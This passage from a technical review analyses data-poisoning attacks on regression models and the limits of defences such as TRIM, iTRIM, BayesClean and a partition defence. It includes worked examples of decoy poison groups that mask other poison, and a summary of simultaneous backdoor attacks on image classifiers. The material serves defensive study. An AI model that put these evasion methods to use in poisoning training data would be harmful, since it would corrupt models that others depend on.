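BayesClean did better than most other defences at large poison ratios, roughly above 0.2 to 0.3, even against attackers who tried to stay hidden. Its benefit was also steadier as the ratio rose. At low ratios and against attackers who cared only about damage, it was merely competitive.

The constant model suggests why. These are again calculations, with ε = 0.3 and the flagged samples excluded:

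| Distance d | MSE, no defence | MSE, TRIM | MSE, BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 1.94 |

BayesClean excludes all the poison in every row, yet its model recovers only part of the lost accuracy. The band is centred on the poisoned fit, so the clean samples inside it are mostly those close to that fit, and training on them keeps the new model close to the poisoned one. BayesClean therefore avoids TRIM's worst failures, but its gain is about two thirds smaller than TRIM's at a distance of 3 and two fifths smaller at a distance of 5. A defender could repeat the procedure on the full dataset with the band centred on the new fit, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a single pass.

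The wider band also protects the poison. In this example, the poison's residual can never exceed √((1 − ε)/ε) times σ, however far away it lies, which is 1.53σ at a ratio of 0.3. The poison is therefore only flagged in all four rows, and a defender who kept the flagged samples would keep all of it.

The narrow cutoff also discards many good samples when the data isn't poisoned. If the residuals are normally distributed, about 62% of clean samples lie more than 0.5σ from the prediction. Losing them may not matter with thousands of samples, since the cutoff removes as many above the line as below it. But the Boston data would shrink from 253 samples to about 97, which would have to fit a model with 13 inputs.

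A trusted set can be a good alternative. DUTI, an older defence that uses one, also did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted samples, fewer than the number of inputs. It had 48 to 296 on the other datasets.

On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, although defences made those models worse more often. It is still unclear how BayesClean would perform against an attacker who knows about it, because the attack in these tests measures its risk of detection against the clean model's normal scatter, not against BayesClean's wider band.

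### When near poison does little harm

Poison close enough to pass as clean data may still do a lot of damage if it always pushes labels in the same direction, because the errors don't cancel out. Lin and colleagues argue that random label noise this close to the clean data can't do much damage, and their results support that. Their noise was as likely to raise a label as to lower it, so the errors largely cancelled out.

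For such poison, the reply holds when the poison ratio is small. In the constant model, 10% poison at a distance of 2 raises the MSE by 4% without a defence and by 11% with TRIM. The MSE rises with the square of the ratio, and at 30% the increases are 36% and 153%. A defender who suspects a large amount of poison close to the clean data might be better off without a trimming defence.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* finds that attackers can steer regression models to a chosen target even when the poison ratio approaches zero. This is compatible with the point above because, in the constant model, the fit moves by only εd, so a tiny ratio ε requires an enormous distance d. Range checks and residual-based defences are good at catching such distant poison.

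The MSE can also understate the harm, because small errors in the same direction add up. Suppose 30% of the power plant's records are 4.4 MW too high, a distance of 1. The undefended model's typical error rises by only about 4%, but its predictions are 1.3 MW too high on average. Over a year of hourly predictions, this bias adds up to about 11,600 megawatt-hours. Ordinary errors of 4.4 MW would add up to only about 400 megawatt-hours if they were independent from hour to hour.

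Poison that makes up a small share of the whole dataset can make up a large share of the samples from particular conditions, as with the contractor's invented summer records. A flexible model's predictions then become less accurate under those conditions. This may help explain why Weerasinghe and colleagues found that attackers needed far fewer poisoned samples to do considerable damage to nonlinear models.

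## Testing the defence against several poison distributions

The partition defence of Lin and colleagues sorts data into two sets, on the assumption that there is one clean group and one poison group. If two meters develop different faults, or two attackers work independently, there are three groups. Two of them then have to go in the same set, and the method does not ensure that those two are the poisoned ones.

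A small example with three groups shows most of what can go wrong. The figures for this example and its variants below are calculations from the published formulas, not experimental results.

### Three groups, two sides

Suppose the weather at the power plant never changes, so a single number is enough to model its output. Let each record's value be the recorded output minus the true output, in units of 30 MW. The clean records make up 60% of the data and all have value 0. Poison group A makes up 20% and comes from a meter that reads 30 MW too high, so its records have value 1. Group B makes up the other 20% and comes from a meter that reads 60 MW too high, so its records have value 2. Without a defence, the model predicts the overall mean of 0.6, which is 18 MW too high.

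The partition defence scores a split by the average squared residual on the excluded set. Whole groups can go into the two sets in six ways:

| Kept set | Excluded set | Model's prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | A and B | 0 | 2.50 |
| A and B | clean | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| clean and A | B | 0.25 | 3.06 |
| B | clean and A | 2 | 3.25 |
| clean and B | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A | clean and B | 1 | 1.00 |

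The correct split, which excludes both A and B, scores 2.5, but separating B from everything else scores higher, whichever side the model trains on. Under the clean model, group A has a squared residual of only 1 and B has 4, so excluding A along with B lowers the average. Keeping A moves the model a quarter of a unit towards B, but this lowers the score less than including A in the average does.

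The model trained on B alone scores highest, but it is 60 MW too high. The defence returns a model for each side of its split, so a defender with a few trusted samples could reject the model trained on B and take the one at 0.25. But neither model is at 0. When there are three groups, the two models returned may not include a good one.

The search also heads for this split from the start. At equal memberships the model predicts 0.6, and the first step admits every sample whose squared residual is below the average:

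| Group | Squared residual at the start | Average over all records | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.36 | 0.64 | admits |
| A | 0.16 | 0.64 | admits |
| B | 1.96 | 0.64 | pushes out |

Group A has the smallest residuals, so the defence pushes it most strongly into the kept set. Later steps don't correct this mistake. As B is removed, the model moves towards the clean data and the push on A weakens, so A's membership stalls a little below 0.6. Once B is almost gone, A's membership rises towards 1. Rounding the memberships early would therefore give the same wrong split as rounding them late.

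Poison group B masks group A. Without B, A would make up a quarter of the remaining records, the model would start at 0.25, and A's squared residual of 0.56 would be three times the average, so the defence would remove A completely. With B present, A lies between the clean data and the worst poison, close to the poisoned model's prediction.

In the wrong split, every excluded record is poisoned, so precision is 100%, but recall is 50%. The defence cuts the model's error from 18 MW to 7.5 MW. A defender who saw only this improvement would have little reason to suspect that half of the poison remained, although a second pass over the kept set would catch it.

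The correct split is also a stopping point. If the ascent started there, the gradient would keep the clean records in and both poison groups out. The defence therefore fails here because of where the ascent starts as well as its score.

### The distance between the poison groups

Now leave A at 1 and put B at 1 + g, so that g is the gap between the two poison groups. The scores become:

| Gap g | Right split | B excluded, model trained on clean and A | Clean and A excluded, model trained on B |
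|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 7.56 | 7.75 |

When the gap is small, the two groups behave like a single poison distribution and the right split scores highest. The score for training on B overtakes it when

$$g^2+g>\tfrac12,$$

which means at a gap of about 0.37. The same split with the model trained on the clean data and A overtakes the right one at about 0.56. In the plant's units, two faulty meters need to disagree by only about 11 MW before the best-scoring split is wrong.

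Gradient ascent can reach the right split at a somewhat larger gap than an optimiser that finds the score's true maximum. At g = 0.5, gradient ascent first includes A, then excludes it again as the model approaches the clean data. It finishes at the right split even though another split scores higher, so the exact optimiser would do worse here. At g = 1, gradient ascent finishes at the wrong split.

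Moving B further away doesn't increase the error that remains after cleaning, because the model stays at 0.25 as long as the defence keeps A and excludes B. B's distance matters only because it raises the average that A has to stay below. An attacker who controls both groups can therefore use B as a decoy for the defence to exclude.

The decoy can also be small. Suppose an attacker has 40% of the records. If all of them lie at 1, the partition defence removes every one. Suppose the attacker instead puts 35% at 1 and 5% at 3 as a decoy. The overall mean is then 0.5, so the clean records and the main poison group both have squared residuals of 0.25, below the average squared residual of 0.55. The first step keeps both groups and excludes only the decoy, which is an eighth of the poison. The excluded set then has a score of 6.9, against 2.0 for the right split, and the model ends up at 0.37.

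A range check before the defence runs could disrupt this attack by deleting the decoy and exposing the main group to the defence, but only if the decoy lies outside the permitted range. If the main group is 25 MW too high and the decoy is 75 MW too high, some decoy records could still pass at a plant whose outputs span 75.5 MW, but only in hours when the true output is near the bottom of the range.

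Real groups have some scatter. If all three have the same amount, it adds the same constant to every score in the tables, so the ranking of these splits doesn't change. But scatter also lets the defence divide a group, which brings back the separate problem of very small excluded sets.

### Smaller poison groups

Counterintuitively, reducing the amount of poison makes the score less reliable. A smaller group A shifts the model less when the defence keeps it, so keeping it worsens the score less, while the score improves just as much from leaving A out of the excluded average. But keeping a smaller group also does less damage to the model.

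| Share of the records in each poison group | Gap beyond which a wrong split scores highest | Gap beyond which the first step admits A | Model's error if only A stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The two thresholds move in opposite directions. If each poison group has a share q of the records, the first step admits A only when

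$$g>\frac{1}{\sqrt q}-2.$$

When there is little poison, the starting model lies close to the clean data, and both poison groups have large residuals under it unless B is very far away.

At 5% in each group and a gap of 1, the first step therefore pushes out all the poison, and a defence that rounded its memberships then would have a perfect split. If the ascent continues, A's gradient changes sign. At the correct split, the bracketed term in A's gradient is about +1.17, so further steps slowly let A back in. With 20% in each group, this term is −0.5, so A would stay out if it were ever excluded.

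Stopping the ascent early helps when the poison groups are small, because the score is higher for the wrong split. It doesn't help when they are large, because the first step already moves the memberships in the wrong direction. A defender who doesn't know the ratio can't tell which case applies, but can save the memberships at several points in the ascent and recheck samples that leave the excluded set late in the run.

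### Poison on both sides of the clean data

Two attackers may also push the prediction in opposite directions. If A's poison is at +1 and B's is at −1, again with 20% of the records each, their effects cancel and the model without a defence correctly predicts 0.

The correct split now scores 1, because every poisoned record has a squared residual of 1 under the clean model. Keeping A and excluding B moves the model to 0.25, further from B, and scores 1.56. Training on B alone scores 1.75. Swapping A and B gives the same scores. A defence that selected splits by this score would replace an accurate model with one that is wrong by 7.5 MW, or by 30 MW if it trained only on one poison group.

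The first step of the ascent does better than the score here. The clean records start with residuals of zero and both poison groups start with squared residuals of 1, while the average squared residual is 0.4, so the step separates clean records from poisoned ones perfectly. But the ascent can stay at this split only while the two poison groups balance exactly. If one is slightly larger, further steps gradually readmit the smaller one, and each readmitted record pushes the model further from the group still excluded.

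TRIM has a related weakness when its estimate of the poison ratio is too low. If the defender enters 0.2 instead of the true 0.4, TRIM keeps all the clean records and has room for half of the poison. A random start will contain slightly more of one poison group than the other, which shifts the model slightly towards the larger group. TRIM then fills the remaining places with that group and stops with the model at +0.25 or −0.25, whereas the model would have been correct with no defence.

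Cancelling poison may not be very common, since an attacker has no reason to arrange it. But faulty sensors drift in both directions, and two unrelated attackers, such as a seller and a buyer of electricity, might want opposite things. Because poison can cancel, comparing the models before and after cleaning is a poor test of a defence. A large change in the predictions may mean that the defence removed harmful poison, or that it removed only one of two poisons that had cancelled each other out.

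### Poison groups that never meet

The poison groups so far pull the same prediction toward different values. If they instead affected different conditions, such as winter and summer, a flexible model could in principle fit each season separately. Masking would still occur, because the partition defence uses a single average as its cutoff for the whole dataset.

Suppose each season has 300 clean records. In winter an attacker adds 100 records at a distance of 1 from the clean ones, and in summer another attacker adds 100 at a distance D. The seasonal models start at 0.25 and 0.25D. The winter poison has a squared residual of 0.5625, and the average over all 800 records is

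$$\tfrac{3}{32}\left(1+D^2\right).$$

The first step keeps the winter poison once D exceeds √5 (about 2.24). At D = 3, the average is 0.94, well above the winter poison's residual, so the step removes only the summer poison.

The score is (1 + D²)/2 if the defence excludes both poison groups and D² if it excludes only the summer group, which is higher whenever D is more than 1. When the groups shared a prediction, keeping A moved the model towards B and so reduced the score from excluding B. With separate seasons, keeping one group doesn't move the prediction for the other, so the defence scores higher by keeping the nearer group whenever their distances differ at all.

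The defended winter model would then be as wrong as the undefended one, while the summer model would be perfect, so the test error averaged over the whole year would show a large improvement. A defender could avoid this by running the defence on each season separately, provided the seasons are the right way to divide the data and each has enough clean records.

### TRIM and the two bends in the loss curve

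TRIM removes all the poison in the original example, with A at 1 and B at 2, if it is given the true poisoning ratio of 0.4. It then keeps 60% of the records at each step. Its random start gives a model at about 0.6, so it keeps all of A and two thirds of the clean records. Refitting on these moves the model to 0.33. The clean records now have smaller residuals than A, so TRIM keeps exactly those records and the model reaches 0.

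The correct number of records is what saves it, since there is no room for A once the clean records are in. With lower guesses, TRIM stops at these models:

| Guessed ratio | What TRIM keeps | Model's prediction | Mean squared residual of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everything | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | clean, A and half of B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | clean and A | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | clean and half of A | 0.14 | 0.12 |
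| 0.4 | clean | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | five sixths of the clean records | 0 | 0 |

A defender who doesn't know the ratio might try to estimate it from the last column, as iTRIM does automatically. Müller and colleagues justify iTRIM's rule by noting that two straight lines, joined at one distinct kink, approximate the training loss well. But two poison distributions produce two kinks. Just below a guess of 0.2, excluding another 1% of the records lowers the loss by about 0.035. Just above it, excluding another 1% lowers the loss by only about 0.005, because TRIM has already excluded all of B and is starting to exclude A. The curve then steepens again and flattens at 0.4.

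iTRIM's settings determine whether the small drop in loss after 0.2 makes it stop there. If the defender rescales the targets to run from 0 to 1, with B at 1 and A at 0.5, and tries guesses 0.02 apart, the loss falls by about 0.0025 from 0.20 to 0.22. This exceeds the published threshold of 0.001, so iTRIM continues and picks 0.42, which is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.005, well within the range that Müller and colleagues found to work, it would stop at 0.22 and keep nine tenths of A.

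The published threshold also fails if A is closer to the clean data. With B still at 1, iTRIM stops too early whenever A is below about 0.3. Finer steps between guesses can also make it stop too early, because each step changes the loss by less. A defender who tries many closely spaced guesses to get a more accurate estimate could therefore get a much less accurate one.

The threshold-free method of Bilgiç and colleagues, which fits two straight lines to the increases in the loss, also fails to remove A in this example. With 100 records and a kept set that grows from 50, the increases are 0 for each of the ten remaining clean records, 1 for each record in A and 2 for each in B. Two lines can't fit these three levels exactly. The total squared error is 2.22 with a break after 80 records and 2.49 with a break after 60, so the method estimates that 80 records are clean and keeps A.

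Both methods would be safer if they looked for the last clear bend instead of assuming that there is only one. On noisy data, the last bend is the hardest to see because it comes from the poison nearest to the clean data. Plotting the whole curve takes no extra computation, and an unexpected flat stretch in the middle is a useful warning.

### Concentrated and divided poison

The example suggests that attackers should divide their poison. However, the best-known work on arranging poisoned samples, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), found an advantage in concentrating them. Its attacks targeted linear classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

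The attacks had to work against five separate defences, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every category. Three of the defences proved vulnerable to tight clusters:

- One removes samples that are far from their nearest neighbours. In a cluster, the poisoned samples are one another's neighbours.
- Another looks for samples that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the inputs. A cluster is more likely to become one of those patterns.
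- The third fits a model to everything and removes the samples with the largest losses. Fitting one sample in a cluster means fitting them all, so the model has more to gain from doing so.

The third defence most resembles residual-based cleaning in regression. In the earlier power plant example, the 100 poisoned records at 35 °C defeat a single round of deletion in the same way.

Clusters didn't evade the other two defences, which measure distances from the centre of each category, because a small amount of poison can't move those centres much. Koh and colleagues evaded them by treating the defence as a constraint and searching for the most harmful samples it would accept.

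Poison can be concentrated in a few distinct samples without becoming less effective. For two-category classification with logistic regression or support vector machines (both standard linear classifiers), Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can reproduce the effect of any set of poisoned samples with just two distinct ones, one in each category, repeated as often as necessary, without increasing the total amount of poison. The proof assumes that the region of samples a defence accepts stays fixed and is convex, meaning that any point between two accepted samples is also accepted. Adding a little random noise to each copy is enough to prevent a defender from catching the attack by deleting repeated records.

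Something similar holds for the constant model. Least squares responds only to the average of the poisoned targets, so 40% of the records at 1.5 pull it to 0.6, exactly as A and B do together. The partition defence responds quite differently to the two attacks:

| Poison | Model without a defence | Model after the partition defence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at 1.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20% at 1 and 20% at 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

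The better of the two strategies probably depends on whether the model can fit the poison. A cluster at unusual inputs can tilt the fitted line towards itself and so shrink its own residuals, which makes concentration attractive. Poison among the clean inputs can't do this while it is in the minority, so its residuals stand out unless a second poison group has larger ones. The strategies also combine well, since an attacker could use two tight clusters, one to damage the model and one for the defence to detect.

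Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, the kind of penalty that ridge regression uses, can make a classifier easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit a small number of poisoned samples. The partition defence, however, needs heavy smoothing when half of the data are poisoned. Koh and colleagues used far less poison and a different kind of model, so their finding may not apply here, but it is a reason to be careful about raising λ as a general precaution.

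### When division helps the defender

Dividing the poison among several distributions can work against the attacker when the poison ratio is above one half. If 40% of the records are clean and the other 60% all lie at 1, the partition defence keeps the poison and excludes the clean data. TRIM also selects the poison, even when given the true ratio.

If the poison is instead split into 30% at +1 and 30% at −1, the starting model is at 0 and the first step keeps only the clean records. TRIM with the true ratio also finds the clean data. No trusted samples are needed because the clean records, though still a minority, are now the largest group consistent with a single model.

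Being the largest group isn't enough for a defence that starts from the average of all the data. With 30% at 1 and 30% at 2, the overall mean is 0.9, right next to the nearer poison group:

| Group | Share | Squared residual at the start | Average over all records | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean, at 0 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.69 | pushes out |
| A, at 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.69 | admits |
| B, at 2 | 0.3 | 1.21 | 0.69 | pushes out |

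Rounding at this point leaves one model at 1, trained on A, and another at 0.86, trained on a mixture of clean data and B. Both are badly wrong, so choosing between them with ten trusted samples could only give the less bad one. If all the poison had come from one distribution, one side of the split would have contained only clean data.

TRIM also gets stuck here. It keeps A and fills the remaining places with clean records, which gives a model at 0.75. The exact solution of the trimmed problem is still correct, because the clean data are the only group large enough to fill 40% of the dataset with no error. When the 60% was a single poison group, any part of it that made up 40% of the dataset fitted as well as the clean data, so even an exact solution could have been either poisoned or clean.

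Proda starts from many small groups, so it has a good chance of finding this solution. It must be given the number of records to keep, and the clean data must be larger than every poison group. No such method can solve the case where the groups are equal in size. An attacker who knows this would keep the poison in one group when they control most of the data, and split it into several when they control less than half.

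### Tests with several attacks at once

There is little published evidence on how often any of this happens in practice. Lin and colleagues test their four attacks one at a time in the open draft, and there seems to be no published test of a residual-based regression defence against a deliberate mixture of attacks.

Some single attacks contain more than one poison group. StatP produces several clusters, and label flipping moves high targets to the bottom of the permitted range and low targets to the top. The partition defence's high recall against flipped labels might therefore look like evidence that it can handle several poison distributions.

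It is weak evidence, because a flexible model usually has only one group of flipped labels to deal with in each part of the data. The true targets at any particular combination of inputs tend to be similar, so flipping moves nearly all of them in the same direction. The groups also tend to be about equally far from the clean data, because the attack starts with the samples whose targets it can move furthest. The masking in the examples above needs one group that is clearly further away than another.

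Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test on image classifiers in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains them. To their knowledge, all earlier work had evaluated one backdoor at a time. They put seven into CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, poisoning about 8% of the images in total, and six into a set of German traffic signs, poisoning about 10%. Each attack had its own target category and its own images.

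The models learned all the attacks together and stayed accurate on clean images. Against six existing defences, the attacks succeeded on average 64% of the time on the photographs and 84% on the traffic signs.

One of the failures is that of Neural Cleanse, an older defence. For each category, it finds the smallest change that would push every image into that category, then looks for categories where the change is unusually small compared with the median. This works if an attacker has targeted one category, but when enough are targeted, the median itself becomes small and none of them stands out. In the three-group example, the partition defence misses group A in much the same way, because group B has raised the average it compares A with.

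Attacks can also strengthen one another. On the traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger succeeded only 1% of the time alone but over 90% of the time alongside the other triggers. Alex and colleagues suspect that another trigger in the same corner made the model sensitive to that area. A defender who tested each attack separately would have dismissed this one as harmless.

The paper's own defence, BaDLoss, compares samples with a trusted set instead of with the rest of the data. It trains a model for 30 rounds and records how the loss on each image changes. It then measures how far each record is from the closest records among 250 images known to be clean, discards the 40% of images with the largest distances, and retrains on the rest. An image can look suspicious because the model learns it unusually slowly or quickly, so the defence doesn't depend on poison having a high loss.

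With all the attacks present, BaDLoss cut their average success rate to 8% on the photographs and 10% on the traffic signs. But it discards 40% of the data when at most a tenth is poisoned, which gives it a large margin for error and lowers the model's accuracy on clean images. In the tests with single attacks on the photographs, that accuracy was 85% with BaDLoss and 92% with no defence. On the traffic signs, BaDLoss protected less well against single attacks, which succeeded 33% of the time on average, about three times as often as when all the attacks were present.

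The percentages come from classifiers with hidden triggers, so they can't be carried over to a power plant, but the use of a trusted set probably can. In the three-group example, a few records known to lie at 0 would show that A is 30 MW too high whether or not B is present, because the poison doesn't move those records.

A mixed test for regression would be easy to build from the additive attack of Lin and colleagues. Instead of adding 2 to every altered label, a tester could add 1 to a random 20% of the labels and 2 to another 20%. For a flexible model, this would reproduce the three-group example at every input. According to the calculations, the partition defence will then remove the labels that moved by 2 and keep those that moved by 1. The tester should report recall separately for each poison distribution, because an overall recall of 50% could mean that the defence finds half of each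 or that it finds all of one and none of the other.

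## Knowing when clean and poisoned data cannot be told apart

Some of the failures described so far are specific to one method. Proda would almost certainly solve the power plant example where TRIM gets stuck, and TRIM with the true ratio removes the poison that the partition defence misses in the three-group example. A defender who meets such a failure can switch methods.

Other failures would occur with any method. To prove this, we only need to find two different clean relations that, each with its own poison, could have produced exactly the same dataset. A method that uses only the dataset behaves the same way in both cases, so it can't be reliable in both. Computing time is another limit, because even when the data contain enough information, extracting it may take too long.

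### Groups that could swap roles

Suppose half of the plant's records follow one line and the other half follow a parallel line 30 MW higher, in the same weather and with the same scatter. Either the lower line is right and a faulty meter added 30 MW to the upper records, or the upper line is right and the meter subtracted 30 MW from the lower records. The dataset is the same either way. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses a shift like this to explain why no single answer can be reliable when only half of the data are clean.

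The argument extends to k groups of equal size, each following its own plausible regression function. Suppose the functions are so far apart that no model is close to two of them. A method that returns two models can then be right for at most two of the k possible choices of clean group. If every choice is equally likely,

$$P(\text{one of the two models is close to the clean function}) \;\le\; \frac{2}{k}$$

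Choosing the models at random doesn't help, because the bound holds for every pair that the method might return.

With k = 2, two models can be enough, one for each line. A single model has at best an even chance of being right. A defender who has to choose one may prefer a model halfway between the lines, which is always wrong but never by more than 15 MW.

With k = 3, two models can succeed at most two times in three. If the lines are at 0, 30 and 60 MW, the possibilities include:

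| Models returned | Clean line at 0 | Clean line at 30 | Clean line at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 30 | found | found | missed |
| 0 and 60 | found | missed | found |
| 30 and 60 | missed | found | found |
| 30 and 30 | missed | found | missed |

The last row shows what the partition defence would return if it rounded its memberships after the first step. Its starting model is at 30, so that step keeps the middle group and excludes the other two, whose average is also 30. Splitting the whole groups differently does no better here, because two of the three always fall on the same side. The partition defence therefore has a one-in-three chance, half of what the bound allows.

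The bound is an average over the choices of clean group, so a method can do better on some choices. For example, a method that always returned the two lowest lines would succeed every time at a plant whose faulty meters only read too high, but its success would depend on a lucky assumption about the faults.

The groups can differ in size. If they make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the data and the defender knows only that at least 30% is clean, any of them could be the clean one. Size helps only if the defender has a reason to think the clean group is the largest. But the groups must be alike in everything else the defender could check. For example, the defender could spot invented records if their temperatures disagreed with those from a public weather service.

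Flexible models allow many more candidates. Suppose the data again lie on two parallel lines, and the model can switch between them at nine temperatures, which divide the range into ten parts. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, each of which fits half of the data. Two models cover at most 0.2% of these curves. If the clean relation has to be smooth, only the two unbroken lines remain, which is why a preference for smooth functions helped Lin and colleagues at a ratio of 0.5.

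### Clean and poisoned data that overlap

When less than half of the data are poisoned, an attacker can no longer hide an arbitrarily large error, but can still hide a smaller one. Take 400 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, and sort the outputs into ordinary, low and high:

| | Ordinary | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, clean records | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Case 1, poisoned records | 0 | 0 | 100 |
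| Case 2, clean records | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Case 2, poisoned records | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dataset in both cases | 300 | 100 | 100 |

The two sets of clean records differ in a quarter of their members, the largest difference that 20% poison can hide completely.

Total variation distance measures this kind of difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions with densities p₁ and p₂,

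$$\mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2)=\tfrac12\int |p_1-p_2|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. In the table it is 0.25.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives a short proof that an attacker can make two clean distributions produce identical data if they are ε/(1 − ε) apart. Write δ for this distance. Each distribution then consists of a shared part c and a part of its own:

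$$p_1=(1-\delta)\,c+\delta\,q_1,\qquad p_2=(1-\delta)\,c+\delta\,q_2$$

If p₁ is the clean distribution, the attacker draws the poison from q₂. If p₂ is clean, the attacker draws it from q₁. Because (1 − ε)δ = ε, the results are the same:

$$(1-\varepsilon)p_1+\varepsilon q_2=(1-2\varepsilon)\,c+\varepsilon q_1+\varepsilon q_2=(1-\varepsilon)p_2+\varepsilon q_1$$

If the distributions are closer than δ, the attacker needs only part of the poison to make them match and can use the rest to add the same arbitrary samples to both.

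In regression, p₁ and p₂ describe the inputs and the target together. Suppose two candidate lines have the same slope and inputs but differ by a in their intercepts, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the distance between them is 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives the largest shift that the attacker can hide:

$$a=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

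The table also gives the largest hidden difference in slope for a single, normally distributed input, which a similar calculation shows is 2σ tan(πδ/2) per standard deviation of the input. The megawatt figures assume noise of 4.4 MW, the oracle's typical error on the power plant data.

| Poison ratio ε | Distance ε/(1 − ε) | Hidden intercept shift | Same shift at the plant | Hidden slope difference |
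|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.28σ | 1.2 MW | 0.35σ |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64σ | 2.8 MW | 0.83σ |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.13σ | 5.0 MW | 1.60σ |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.93σ | 8.5 MW | 3.46σ |

At a ratio of 0.5 the formula gives no finite value, because the attacker can hide a shift of any size, as with the two parallel lines.

The safest answer is the line halfway between the candidates, which is wrong by half of the hidden shift in either case. At a ratio of 0.2, that error is 0.32σ, or 1.4 MW. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it, because both cases produce the same distribution. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proves a general version, in which the limit is set by either the sampling error or the error from overlap, whichever is larger. For a model with p coefficients and n samples, the two are roughly equal when ε is √(p/n). For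 a linear model of the power plant, with five coefficients and 9,568 records, that is about 2%. Poison well below this ratio would do less harm than sampling error if the defender used the best possible method.

The limit also shows how much of a method's error is avoidable. In the earlier example with 30% poison at a distance of 2, TRIM's fit was 1.24σ too high. No method can guarantee an error below 0.57σ at that ratio, and taking the median of the targets would have achieved that limit. More than half of TRIM's error was therefore avoidable. For models with inputs, *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* (2017) shows that the fits with the greatest depth, a measure of how centrally a fit runs through the data, reach the best possible error rates under the same kind of poisoning.

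Residual-based defences are weak against poison that reaches the limit. At a ratio of 0.2, all of the poison lies above the midpoint between the two lines, on average 1.6σ above the clean line. The residuals then form two humps with a dip of only 5% between them, so in most datasets they would look like a single hump. At a ratio of 0.4 the dip is 37%, so a defender could see that something was wrong but still couldn't tell which hump was clean.

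The limit holds when the attacker knows the clean distribution and can give the poison any shape, and the defender considers both candidates possible. It holds even if the defender knows the poison ratio and the noise exactly. An attacker who can choose which clean records to overwrite, instead of only adding new ones, can hide almost twice as much at low ratios (0.51σ at a ratio of 0.1 and 1.05σ at 0.2).

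### Lists of models when the clean data are a minority

Once more than half of the data are poisoned, no single estimate can have a worst-case guarantee, as *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) notes. List-decodable linear regression asks for less. A share α of the samples follows

$$y=\beta\cdot x+\text{noise}$$

and the rest are arbitrary. The learner must return a short list of vectors, at least one of them close to β. Here α is the clean share, 1 − ε, not the ratio to the clean count.

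The list has to grow as α shrinks, because the data could consist of 1/α equal groups with different relations, any of which could be the clean one. If 10% of the data are clean, a list that is guaranteed to contain a good model needs at least ten entries. The partition defence returns two models, so it can't guarantee a good one once the clean share is a third or less.

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proves that a list of roughly this length is enough when the inputs and noise are normally distributed. The proof considers a candidate only if it fits some set of samples that makes up α/2 of the data. Two candidates that are far apart agree on very few samples, so their sets barely overlap. This means that fewer than 4/α candidates can all be far apart from one another.

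Even the best model on the list may not be very accurate. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that its error can be about σ/α, ignoring a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited data and computing time. With a clean share of 0.1, that is around ten times the noise. Their proof extends the overlap argument from two candidates to many by constructing one data distribution that is consistent with more well-separated candidates than the list can hold.

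The result also depends on the inputs being well spread out, a condition called anti-concentration. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) prove in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* that a short list can be impossible without it. For example, suppose there are d yes-or-no inputs, each independently "yes" half of the time, and the true target is 1 when one particular input is "yes" and 0 otherwise. An attacker who supplies half of the data can add records with the opposite target, so that the target looks like a coin flip unrelated to any input. For every input, half of the records then agree with it, and those records look exactly like clean data. All d inputs are equally good candidates, so a list with fewer than d models can miss the right one. Many real datasets store categories as yes-or-no columns, so a defender shouldn't assume that the guarantee for normally distributed inputs applies.

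### Limits on fast methods

A proof that a short list exists doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Drawing small random groups, as Proda does, and keeping every model that fits enough of the data would work for models with few inputs, but models with many inputs would need too many draws. If 30% of the samples are clean, groups of five are enough for the power plant data's four inputs and a constant, and about 1,900 draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean group. The House data have 28 inputs, so the groups would need 29 samples, and the same chance would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ draws.

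Karmalkar and colleagues developed the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs d for any fixed clean share α, but the exponent rises steeply as α falls. The number of samples the algorithm needs is roughly d/α raised to a power proportional to 1/α⁴, although Diakonikolas and colleagues show that about d/α³ samples contain enough information.

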